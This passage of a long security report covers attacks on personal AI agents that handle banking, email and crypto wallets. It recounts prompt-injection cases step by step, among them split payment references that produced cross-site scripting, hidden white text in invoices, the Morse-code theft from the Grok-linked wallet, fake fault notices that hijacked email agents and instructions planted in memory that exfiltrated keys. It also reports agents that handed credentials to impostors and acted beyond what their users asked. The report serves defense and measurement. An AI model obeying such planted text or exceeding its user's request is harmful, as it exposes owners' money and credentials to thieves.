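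Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more powerful attack at the company's own bank. The bank's chatbot read text and repeated parts of it in its answers, and the bank's website ran certain text in those answers as code. This old kind of web flaw is called cross-site scripting. An attacker who got the chatbot to repeat the right text could run code inside the customer's banking session.

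Bank transfers in the euro area allow only 140 characters of reference text and forbid the symbols such code requires. The researchers got around both limits by splitting the code across two one-cent payments and spelling out the forbidden symbols. They relied on the chatbot to join the parts and restore the symbols. The same references would almost certainly have been harmless on an ordinary transaction page.

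In the researchers' test, the code only retrieved the customer's email address. They write that only the bank's second factor would have stopped similar code from emptying the account. An agent that can read the bank's codes weakens that protection.

The test with payment references was not fully realistic because the researchers, who did not want to send many suspicious payments through a live bank, repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the chatbot. The test therefore doesn't quite prove that the two payments would have worked after an innocent question. The researchers also hijacked a session by asking the chatbot to add the payee named in a PDF invoice, which contained the instructions in white text on a white background. Paying invoices is a common job for an agent. They reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and within two days the bank had changed its website to display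 such text instead of running it.

Both attacks targeted chatbots built by banks, but a personal agent that lists its owner's transactions also reads payment references, even if its data connection is read-only. If the agent can also send email, an attacker could use a payment reference to instruct it to forward the owner's messages.

### Deceiving the agent without a hidden command

An attacker can also lie to the agent. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) uses the term "agent phishing" for attacks in which a believable request arrives through a normal channel and the agent acts on it before checking who sent it. Varonis, which sells data security products, set up an OpenClaw agent with a Gmail inbox full of invented business documents and fake credentials, then tested the agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

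In one test, someone posing as a team leader named Dan wrote from an outside Gmail address and asked for login details, claiming an emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent him cloud keys, database passwords and server credentials. In another, the sender of a casual email asked for that week's customer list for a presentation, and the agent sent a file on 247 invented companies. It failed both tests even when stricter instructions told it to verify a sender's identity before acting on sensitive requests.

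The agent did better with technical tricks. When an email asked it to connect a Google account to a fake timesheet service, it looked up where the login would lead, judged the site suspicious and stopped. A fake gift card offer fooled it only under the looser instructions, and it entered made-up credentials. Stricter instructions helped there, but they did not stop it from sending credentials to Dan.

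Varonis acknowledges that agent phishing and prompt injection can overlap, since a request for credentials is also a kind of instruction. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the message would be acceptable if it really came from the person it names. A real team leader might ask for login details in an emergency, but no one has a legitimate reason to put a command to install software in their contact name.

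If a model never mistook outside text for an instruction, the attack through the contact's name would fail, because the model would treat the whole name as data. A forged electricity bill could still succeed, because it contains no instruction, just a false account number. Preventing this requires checking that the account belongs to the electricity company, for example by comparing the number with the one on earlier bills or asking the owner.

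The Hacker News, a security news site, similarly distinguishes between the two OpenClaw studies. A software update fixed the flaw Imperva found, but the weakness Varonis found calls for limits on what the agent may do on its own. Checks on who is sending a message can also fail because of ordinary programming errors. Another analysis of OpenClaw found that its software for five chat services, including Slack and Microsoft Teams, identified approved users by their display names, which anyone could copy. The developers have since fixed this.

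Fake shops and fake bank pages can deceive an agent even when they contain no text addressed to it. For *Scamlexity* (August 2025), Guardio, a company that sells scam protection, built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet found the watch, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the order without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio does not give the number of runs, so the test does not show how often Comet would make this mistake.

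iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that when the outlet tried shopping with Comet, the browser filled the cart but would not enter payment or personal details. This is consistent with Guardio's result, since Comet also stopped in some of Guardio's runs, but an owner could easily mistake a few such refusals for a fixed rule.

Guardio also emailed Comet from a ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at Wells Fargo. The email linked to a phishing page that criminals were already using. Comet marked the email as a task, opened the link, asked the user to enter their bank login and helped fill in the form. The user never had to look at the email, so they had little chance to notice the sender's address. A passkey would have protected the user because it works only on the bank's real site.

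A third test combined deception with hidden text. Comet followed a link to supposed blood test results and reached a page that asked visitors to prove they were human. Text that human visitors couldn't see described the check as a special one that an AI could complete for its user, and Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file. The researchers wrote the text to persuade the agent that clicking would help its user, not to order it to ignore its instructions, so a filter that looks for commands might miss it. In a later Guardio test, covered by NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam*, Comet fell for a phishing scam in less than four minutes.

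### Confirmed thefts

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, mostly with their own accounts or invented data, and no customer lost money. The best-documented theft by prompt injection took place in May 2026, when an attacker took three billion DRB cryptocurrency tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts their value at the time near $174,000, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000.

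The wallet belonged to a service called Bankr, which lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing requests in plain language. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account had received one in this way, and according to Bankr's founder, nobody at Grok's developer xAI managed it. The theft reportedly happened as follows:

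1. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked more of Bankr's transfer features.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok on X with a payment request in Morse code.
3. Grok translated the message and published the result in plain English, with a tag that addressed it to Bankr's bot.
4. Bankr's bot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

The attacker deleted the original message, so the account of the Morse code rests on other people's posts from the time. But the transfer is visible on the blockchain, and Bankr blamed prompt injection. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, also treats the loss as actual harm.

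No one had to steal a password or a private key. Grok's translation of the Morse code did harm only because Bankr accepted Grok's public posts as payment orders. An earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the developers left out that protection when they rewrote the software. They have since restored it in a stronger form and added a setting that stops the agent from acting on replies on X.

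Bankr said the attacker returned 80% of the funds. BeInCrypto reports that a group from the token's community rejected any suggestion of a friendly settlement, because the attacker offered the money only after the community had identified him. A victim whose attacker stayed anonymous might have recovered nothing.

The cause of a second theft from Bankr users later that month is less clear. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that an attacker got into 14 wallets and that Bankr promised to repay all losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) estimates the losses at $170,000 or more. Yu Xian, a founder of the security company SlowMist, said the attacker had again exploited the connection between Grok and Bankr's bot. However, his post quoted the bot's own explanation, and a language model's account of why a theft happened may be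 wrong.

One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account and suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. Bankr told affected users to create new wallets on clean devices and check their computers for malicious software, advice that would also fit a theft of keys. The losses are well established, but it is unclear whether prompt injection caused them.

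Criminals have also tried to reach agents that belong to ordinary users. Blaze Media's *Scammers are now using AI chatbots for financial extortion* (2026) reports that some group descriptions on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, told visiting agents to send cryptocurrency to a particular wallet. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These findings show that people are attempting such attacks, but not that any agent paid. Strange transfers can also happen without an attack. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* mentions a bot that sent tokens worth about $250,000 to a stranger because of a coding error.

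No theft from an ordinary bank account through prompt injection appears to have been publicly confirmed. Cryptocurrency is a more attractive target, since a program can often send it without a one-time code and no bank can reverse the payment. But thefts from bank accounts would also be harder to recognize, because the bank would see an ordinary login and the owner might not know which of the hundreds of pieces of text the agent read that day caused the payment. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that such thefts have not happened.

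## How often injected instructions succeed

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. In tests published in 2026, it ranged from 0% to 97%. Most of this spread comes from the attacks the testers used, the tools they gave the agent and the way they counted, so a rate means little without those details.

### What the rate counts

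Suppose a tester sends an agent ten malicious emails in each of 20 scenarios, and 10 of the 200 emails work, spread across eight scenarios. The success rate is 5% per attempt and 40% per scenario. VentureBeat, which compared several developers' reports, regards the per-scenario count as the harder test. That count is also closer to what an attacker who can keep trying would achieve. OpenAI instead publishes the share of attempts that the model resisted, so its 99.79% corresponds to an attack success rate of 0.21%.

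The success rate doesn't account for the attacker's effort. A phrase copied from an old research paper and an email that an expert spent a week refining each count as one attempt. A low rate can therefore mean that the model is hard to fool or that the testers used weak attacks.

Most tests also end when the agent sends the data or requests the payment, so they don't measure whether the bank would stop the payment. If an agent followed 1% of injected payment orders and the bank stopped half of those payments, 0.5% of attempts would cause a loss. The bank would stop fewer payments if the agent could read the owner's one-time codes, but the measured attack success rate would be the same.

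### Leaks from a simulated bank account

Many researchers use AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Its banking part gives an agent 11 tools for working with an invented account and pairs 16 user tasks with 9 attacker goals, making 144 combinations. The tester places the attacker's text in data that the agent reads during the task. AgentDojo measures how often the agent completes its task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

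*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) used this bank to test whether an agent would leak personal data it had seen while working. The six models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4. The injected text was written as if it came from the user, and asked the agent to email details such as the account balance and home address to an outsider. Most models leaked something in about 20% of cases, and Llama 4 did so in 40%.

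The models were more careful with passwords. When the attacker asked only for the password, five of the six never sent it. When the attacker asked for a password and one other detail, models often refused to send the password but sent the other detail, which the researchers counted as a successful attack. In that version, GPT-3.5 Turbo sent the password in 3 of 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama 4 in 12.5%. An attacker who didn't mention a password succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% of the time. Their caution therefore seems to depend on how sensitive the requested item sounds, and a balance or an address sounds less sensitive than a password.

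The researchers then added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48, and the attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average. They worked more often when the user had asked about account information or security alerts than when the user had asked for a payment, probably because a request for data stands out less when the agent is already looking up data. In every case the attacker was trying to get data, not move money, so this doesn't show that payments are safer.

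On the original 16 tasks, two defenses cut the attack success rate to zero: a detector that scans tool output for attacks, and repeating the user's instructions after every tool call. On the larger set of 48 tasks, no defense reached zero, and repeating the instructions was much less effective. The detector still worked well but made the agent fail more of its ordinary tasks.

The attackers in this study used fixed wordings and could not adapt them to the defenses. Their best variant picked the most effective of several known templates for each task. Knowing the user's name and the model's name raised the success rate from 12.69% to 16.79%, and a criminal could often find out both. Newer models probably resist these wordings better, but a real attacker would not be limited to them.

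### Hijacking real email agents

A study of email agents shows how much a better attack can raise the success rate. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), whose current version includes models from 2026, Wu, Nan and colleagues first tried well-known injection templates, which told the agent more or less openly to do something else. These succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of attempts, so a test limited to them would have found that the agents resisted more than 90% of attacks.

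They then wrote emails that looked like automatic notices of a technical fault in the mailbox. Each email presented the attacker's goal, such as forwarding a private message, as a repair the agent had to make before it could finish the user's task. Following the attacker's instructions therefore seemed to be part of helping the user, so the agent did not have to choose between the two.

The controlled test covered six models and four goals: stealing private mail, sending phishing emails to the user's contacts, showing the user false information, and filling or emptying mail folders. The researchers made 20 attempts for each combination of model and goal, spread across four software frameworks for building agents. The attack succeeded in 353 of the 480 attempts, or 73.54%. It succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.5%) and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2 (85%). When the researchers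 removed only the fake fault from the emails, the overall rate fell to 23.13%.

They also tested 63 working email applications, each with all six models, using Gmail accounts they had set up themselves. The attacker had to get the agent to hand over a billing email stored in the mailbox. The researchers kept trying until they succeeded in each of the 378 combinations, which took 1.84 attempts on average. Because they stopped only at a success, the 100% success rate is less informative than the number of attempts. About 54% of attempts succeeded (378 of 696). A further test across ten email providers gave almost the same result.

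The researchers found these applications by searching GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models, so the results may not apply to assistants from large companies. But 57 of the 63 applications could act without asking the user to confirm each step, as many personal agents do. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. An agent that will forward a billing email could presumably also forward a bank's password-reset link.

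| Defense | Attack success rate over 480 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 73.54% |
| Warnings and markers in the text sent to the model | 60.63% to 72.92% |
| A language model that looks for attacks | 69.58% to 71.04% |
| A check that each action fits the user's task | 37.50% |
| Rules on which tools the agent may use for the task | 26.67% |
| A check of the claimed fault with the email provider, plus a check of the action | 0% |

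Instead of looking for suspicious text, the most successful defense checked with the email provider whether the mailbox really had the fault described in the email, and blocked the action if it did not. If the fault was real, the defense also checked that the proposed repair made sense, because a full mailbox doesn't justify sending its contents to a stranger. Wu and colleagues designed this check against their own attack, so the attack's zero success rate does not show how well the defense would work against an attacker who knew about it. It would not catch a forged electricity bill, because the email provider has no record of the supplier's account number.

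### Current models

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) includes a test of agents that read malicious outside text while coding, using tools or operating a screen. TechFeed reports that the test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and that Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and government AI institutes in the UK and the US. The test replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

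| Model and test | Who reported it | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | Anthropic | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, automated attacks | OpenAI | 0.21% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, no safeguards | Anthropic | 31.5% | Not given |
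| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, with safeguards | Anthropic | 0.5% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | Anthropic | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the Gray Swan results and notes that 16.5% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, though the outside partners make it more credible than a purely internal test. The test also used a fixed collection of attacks, so it doesn't measure how Opus 5 would do against someone who studied its refusals and wrote new text in response.

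OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to malicious instructions in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so the result may partly reflect practice against similar attacks. The 0.21% failure rate and Opus 5's 0.2% come from different attacks, so they don't show that the models are equally safe. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

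The agent's tools can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen. In the screen test, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1% even with safeguards on. Using a bank's website is more like the screen test than the coding test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap at OpenAI, where attacks through tools and outside content worked more often than attacks typed directly into the chat.

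The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's scenarios. This is a large improvement, but 129 scenarios cannot rule out a small remaining risk. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty.

The result also applies to Anthropic's own software. The figures for Opus 4.8, 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them, show how much protection the software around a model can provide. Someone who connects the same model to OpenClaw may not get those safeguards, so the higher figure may be the better guide to their risk.

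Public competitions are a harder test when they take place because people can revise attacks that fail, but the entries can become outdated. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) reused 4,300 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to hijack an email assistant. None of the attacks made Meta's Llama 3.3 send an email, though in this test the researchers had also asked the model to look out for suspicious content.

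The same model did much worse with ordinary business emails. When the user asked only for a summary of an email claiming that someone had already authorized the assistant to reply, Llama 3.3 sent a reply in 54.0% of cases. It also replied to 49.8% of emails that only said a reply from the assistant would be welcome. Much of the problem was therefore that it ignored the limits of the user's request. A version trained to resist prompt injection replied even more often, in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases respectively.

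### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 1% rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive attacker reached it in one of Anthropic's tests, and describes it as a meaningful risk.

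| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If the success rate is cut to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes work or might alert the owner, but a minor one if a program can send thousands of emails at almost no cost. The n in the formula counts only malicious texts that the agent reads, so if an agent reads 100 emails a day and none contains an attack, n is zero.

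As with filters, real attempts on an agent are not independent, because some agents are vulnerable to a given kind of attack and others are not. An attacker who has failed 50 times has probably picked a resistant agent. Suppose 10% of agents follow the instructions in one malicious email in ten, and the rest never follow any. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who sends 100 emails to one randomly chosen agent has only about a 10% chance of success. The formula gives 63% because it assumes that every agent has the same 1% chance of following each email.

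The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, 4.7% would grow to 38% within ten and 99% within 100. That estimate is fairly close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, so a rate measured over 100 attempts is more useful than one calculated from a single attempt.

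An attacker who learns from failures succeeds more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. In another experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one AI model write emails to make another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, send a reply that the user had not authorized. A third model judged each failure and suggested improvements. The attacker could send up to 45 emails in each of 150 scenarios, in three separate series of 15. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, while the original emails had worked in 0.67%. For 45 independent emails with a 0.67% chance each, the formula gives about 26%.

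Learning from failures explains only part of this gap. The attacking model had the target's standing instructions and advice on what the target tended to trust, and its first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user that seemed to grant permission and quote it further down in the email. Claude had recognized the original version of one such email as a prompt injection, but it took the forged quotation for the user's own words. But the unauthorized act was only an email reply, and a model might be more careful with a bank transfer.

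Attackers can also practice without the victim noticing. The best emails from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. A thief could therefore test hundreds of versions on a private copy of an agent and send the victim only the best one. That one email could be far more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate in a system card suggests.

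Attempts on different people are also linked. If 1,000 owners use the same model and software, an email that works on one of their agents will probably work on many of the others. The average number of victims per attack could be the same as if the attempts were independent, but the losses would come in large clusters.

### The argument that agents may always fall

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better models will not remove the problem entirely. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, who it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. They apply the same test to an agent's actions.

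Take an agent that pays the rent. An email from the landlord's usual address gives a new account number and mentions that the owner agreed to the change by phone. The email might be honest, or a thief might have broken into the landlord's mailbox and written it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Whether the agent should pay depends on facts outside the email, such as whether the phone call took place.
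2. The agent can check some of these facts before it acts, but not all of them.
3. A thief can make the same claims as an honest landlord without contradicting anything the agent has checked.
4. The agent decides on the basis of what it can observe, so if the two situations look identical, it will pay with the same probability in both.

If the agent pays such a request with probability p, it pays the thief with probability p and refuses the honest landlord with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always pays such requests will pay every thief who sends one. If it never pays them, it will refuse every honest landlord, and if it chooses at random, it will make some errors of both kinds.

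The first premise is why separating instructions from data is not enough. The landlord's email, like a forged bill, may contain a false claim and no instructions. An agent that ignored all claims in emails would be safe from this thief, but it also couldn't act on a genuine change of account. Filters have trouble with false claims too. The researchers tested two injection detectors from Meta on 8,400 emails, half of which contained a false claim of authorization, and the detectors identified those emails about as well as guessing would.

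The fourth premise is hard to dispute, because an agent cannot act on a difference it can't observe. The second and third are more open to challenge. The proof shows what follows if two situations look identical to the agent, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not show every agent will face such a pair. An agent that could ask the owner about the phone call, or look up the landlord's account in a reliable register, could tell the two situations apart. The researchers reply that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones. They also expect agents to face more cases they cannot check as they work with less supervision, but that is a prediction about how people will use agents, which the proof does not establish.

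Even an agent that had the facts right could misjudge what they justify. An email might say that an important client will leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting now. Confirming would help the user if the claim is true, but would help the attacker if it is invented. The researchers tried to test this kind of persuasion separately from forged permission. It rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its success rate reached 79.0% on GPT-5.2. They treat this figure with caution because the attacking model sometimes broke its rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

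### Whether the remaining risk is tolerable

An agent that can't be completely secured can still be safe enough for some jobs. The proof doesn't show how often an agent meets two situations it can't tell apart. If that happens rarely, the overall success rate of injected instructions can be very low. Schneier takes a similar view of the Opus 5 results. He thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but developers are getting better at blocking specific cases.

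The two errors also differ in severity. If the agent refuses an honest landlord, the owner has to make a phone call and approve the payment by hand, but if it pays a thief, the owner may lose a month's rent. An owner can therefore accept many wrong refusals to avoid one wrong payment, for example by requiring the agent to ask before paying any new account. This is less convenient, but the agent can still pay familiar accounts without asking.

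Clear instructions also help, at least when nobody is attacking the agent. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email asked the agent to do one task it was allowed to do and to write to someone outside the company, which it was not allowed to do. When the agents had only a general description of their duties, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still wrote to the outsider in 12% of cases and the other two never did. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also advises people to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access.

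However, the model reads an instruction as text, and an attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore it. A limit enforced by a bank or card company, such as the $100 limit on a preloaded card, does not depend on the model's judgment, so it holds whether the attack success rate is 0.2% or 97%.

The falling rates are weaker evidence that an agent can be trusted with a whole bank account. They come mostly from attacks that developers already knew about or could generate themselves, while the email studies show that a new approach can raise the rate from under 10% to over 70%. Those studies used older models than Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may resist the same emails much better. But an owner who relies on a rate of 0.2% is assuming that attackers will use methods similar to those in the test.

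## Theft of passwords and tokens the agent stores

Even if an agent's model resisted every injected instruction, a thief could copy the credentials the agent stores and use them on another computer.

Weaknesses in access control and exposure may be more common than prompt injection. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies problems that OpenClaw users reported on Reddit and GitHub. Of 521 weaknesses, 35.3% concerned access control, 18.4% exposure and 16.7% injection. Injection may be undercounted, because people report what they notice and a successful injection is easy to miss.

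### Where the credentials are

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in the software's main folder may contain secrets or private data. The table also lists the browser and the company that runs the model.

| Place | What it can hold | How long a thief could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Keys for the model provider, tokens for chat apps, the token that controls the agent | Until the owner replaces them |
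| The agent's databases | Access tokens, and refresh tokens that fetch new ones | Often about an hour for an access token, until revocation for many refresh tokens |
| Browser profile | Login cookies and saved passwords | Minutes for many bank cookies, often weeks for email, until changed for passwords |
| Conversation history | Passwords the owner typed, messages the agent read, old one-time codes | Until changed for passwords, minutes for codes |
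| Long-term memory | Facts about the owner, and any credential the agent wrote down | As long as the credential works |
| The model provider's servers | Text sent to the model, including any passwords and codes in it | The same, for as long as the provider keeps the text |

Old one-time codes no longer work, though the messages around them show where the owner banks. A password typed into a chat is a bigger problem because it may stay in the history long after the owner forgets typing it. OpenClaw automatically removes text that looks like a secret from its logs and transcripts, but according to its documentation, transcripts can still include pasted secrets. An API key (a long password for a program) has a recognizable format, so a filter can detect it more easily than a password made of ordinary words.

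*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenClaw kept API keys and chat tokens in an unencrypted file. Disk encryption protects such a file if someone steals a switched-off laptop, and file permissions keep out other users of the computer. Neither stops a program running under the owner's account, such as malware or a malicious add-on, from reading the file.

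### Control panels left open to the internet

Owners can manage OpenClaw through a control panel, a web page that by default opens only on the computer running the agent, but some owners make it reachable from anywhere. In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by trying to break in, found hundreds of these panels on the public internet.

Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a badly configured panel gave outsiders the agent's whole configuration file, with every credential in it, and months of private messages. An intruder could also write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. They could filter or change messages before the owner saw them, which would be enough to hide a bank's fraud alert.

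OpenClaw treated any connection from the computer it ran on as coming from its owner and required no password. Some owners had installed a reverse proxy on that computer, a program that passes on requests from the internet. Every request then appeared to come from the computer itself, so OpenClaw required no password for these either. The developers have since fixed this flaw.

Counts of exposed installations range from 88 to about 180,000, partly because the software spread quickly and partly because people counted different things. Modat, a security company, started with 1,487 machines that were broadcasting their presence on the network and checked which panels it could reach. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the panel's page title, which also finds panels that require a token, and most of the panels it found did. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, scanned the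 software's usual port (a numbered channel for connections) every day and added up the distinct installations, including any online only briefly.

*What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that the OpenClaw count fell by about 53% from February to the end of March. Part of the drop may be due to a change of method, because the blog compares a count by the company SecurityScorecard with its own search of Censys data. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) cites figures from two search engines, one almost three times the other.

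| Date in 2026 | Installations | Method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 88 | Announced machines with a reachable panel | Modat |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Search for the page title | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Daily scans of the usual port, added up | Cruz |
| 3 February | Over 17,000 | Shodan search engine | McCauley and colleagues |
| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's scans for the software's typical responses | CyberDesserts |
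| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys search for the software on four ports | CyberDesserts |
| May | About 65,000 or 180,000 | Shodan or ZoomEye search engine | Cyera |

These figures don't count thefts, or even panels that anyone could enter. But a token requirement helps only if the token is hard to guess, and Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. He also quotes someone who set up a decoy installation and saw the first probes within minutes.

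Cruz mostly saw installations on rented cloud servers. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home with its default settings would not normally be exposed this way. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, the setup program now also blocks any network installation that would expose the agent without authentication.

### Malicious skills

A skill is an add-on that teaches the agent a task, such as posting on a social network. It consists mainly of written instructions, sometimes with programs attached. Owners download skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Since the agent is supposed to follow a skill, its author can give the agent orders directly, without disguising them as data.

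O'Reilly tested this with a skill that promised to help people think like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how he used a script to add 4,000 fake downloads, which made the skill look popular and safe. People who used it saw a harmless message saying he had hacked them, but a criminal's skill could have copied their credentials.

Criminals soon began publishing malicious skills. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that researchers found 341 of them, and by February more than 800, about 20% of the registry. The campaign mainly targeted the unencrypted credentials file. Paubox describes a partly overlapping set of 386 skills that delivered password-stealing malware to cryptocurrency traders. One attacker's skills had nearly 7,000 downloads, though given O'Reilly's experiment, that number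 may not reflect real victims.

The 20% share implies a registry of only about 4,000 skills, so it is weak evidence about the registry today. Xiong and Zhang counted 65,175 listings in June (*After the Party*, 2026). Malicious skills were still turning up that month. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several, including two with password-stealing malware for Macs.

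An owner can't rely on the registry's safety checks to catch unsafe skills. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills and compared their decisions with those of three automatic scanners. After weighting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that the scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the skills the reviewers flagged. A flag meant only that a skill deserved a closer look, so many of the missed skills may have been harmless. The sample also came from a pool of just 276 skills. Owners can't rely on user reviews either, since 77.86% of all listings had neither stars nor comments.

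### Malware that copies the agent's files

In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer, malware that collects credentials, had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack* describes the malware as a probable variant of Vidar, an existing infostealer. It swept the computer for files and folders with names containing words such as "token", rather than searching for OpenClaw specifically.

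The thief got the token that controls the agent, a private key that identifies the victim's device, and the agent's memory files. The token lets an attacker connect to the agent remotely if its port is exposed (The Hacker News, 2026). Hudson Rock thinks the private key could also help a thief pass as the victim's device, but it did not report that anyone had used the stolen files or taken money.

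Infostealer malware already copies passwords and cookies from browsers, so a user whose computer is infected could lose their bank login even without an agent. If the user has an agent, the thief also gets the agent's tokens and a written record of the user's life. That record could help the thief answer a bank's security questions or write a convincing message to the user's family.

### Instructions planted in memory

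An attacker can also leave instructions in the agent's files and let the agent fetch the credentials later. McCauley and colleagues, who work for the security company HiddenLayer, demonstrated this with a web page:

1. The owner asked the agent to summarize the page, which contained hidden instructions.
2. The agent followed them and ran a program from the researchers' server.
3. The program added orders to a file of regular tasks, which OpenClaw loads into every new conversation and by default works through every 30 minutes.
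4. From then on, the agent checked the researchers' server for new orders and carried them out. One of these was to send its file of API keys and tokens.

Closing the web page or starting a new conversation would not have ended the attack. Changing the stolen keys would not have ended it either, because the agent could have sent the attacker the new ones half an hour later.

The agent's memory makes such planted entries hard to find. MITRE (2026), a US research organization, notes that OpenClaw stored web text, the owner's commands and the output of skills in the same way, without recording how far to trust each or when to delete it. A planted entry can therefore be a false fact rather than a command. If an attacker got the agent to remember a false account number for the landlord, the agent could pay the wrong person weeks later, when the original page or email was gone.

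### Credentials typed into a conversation

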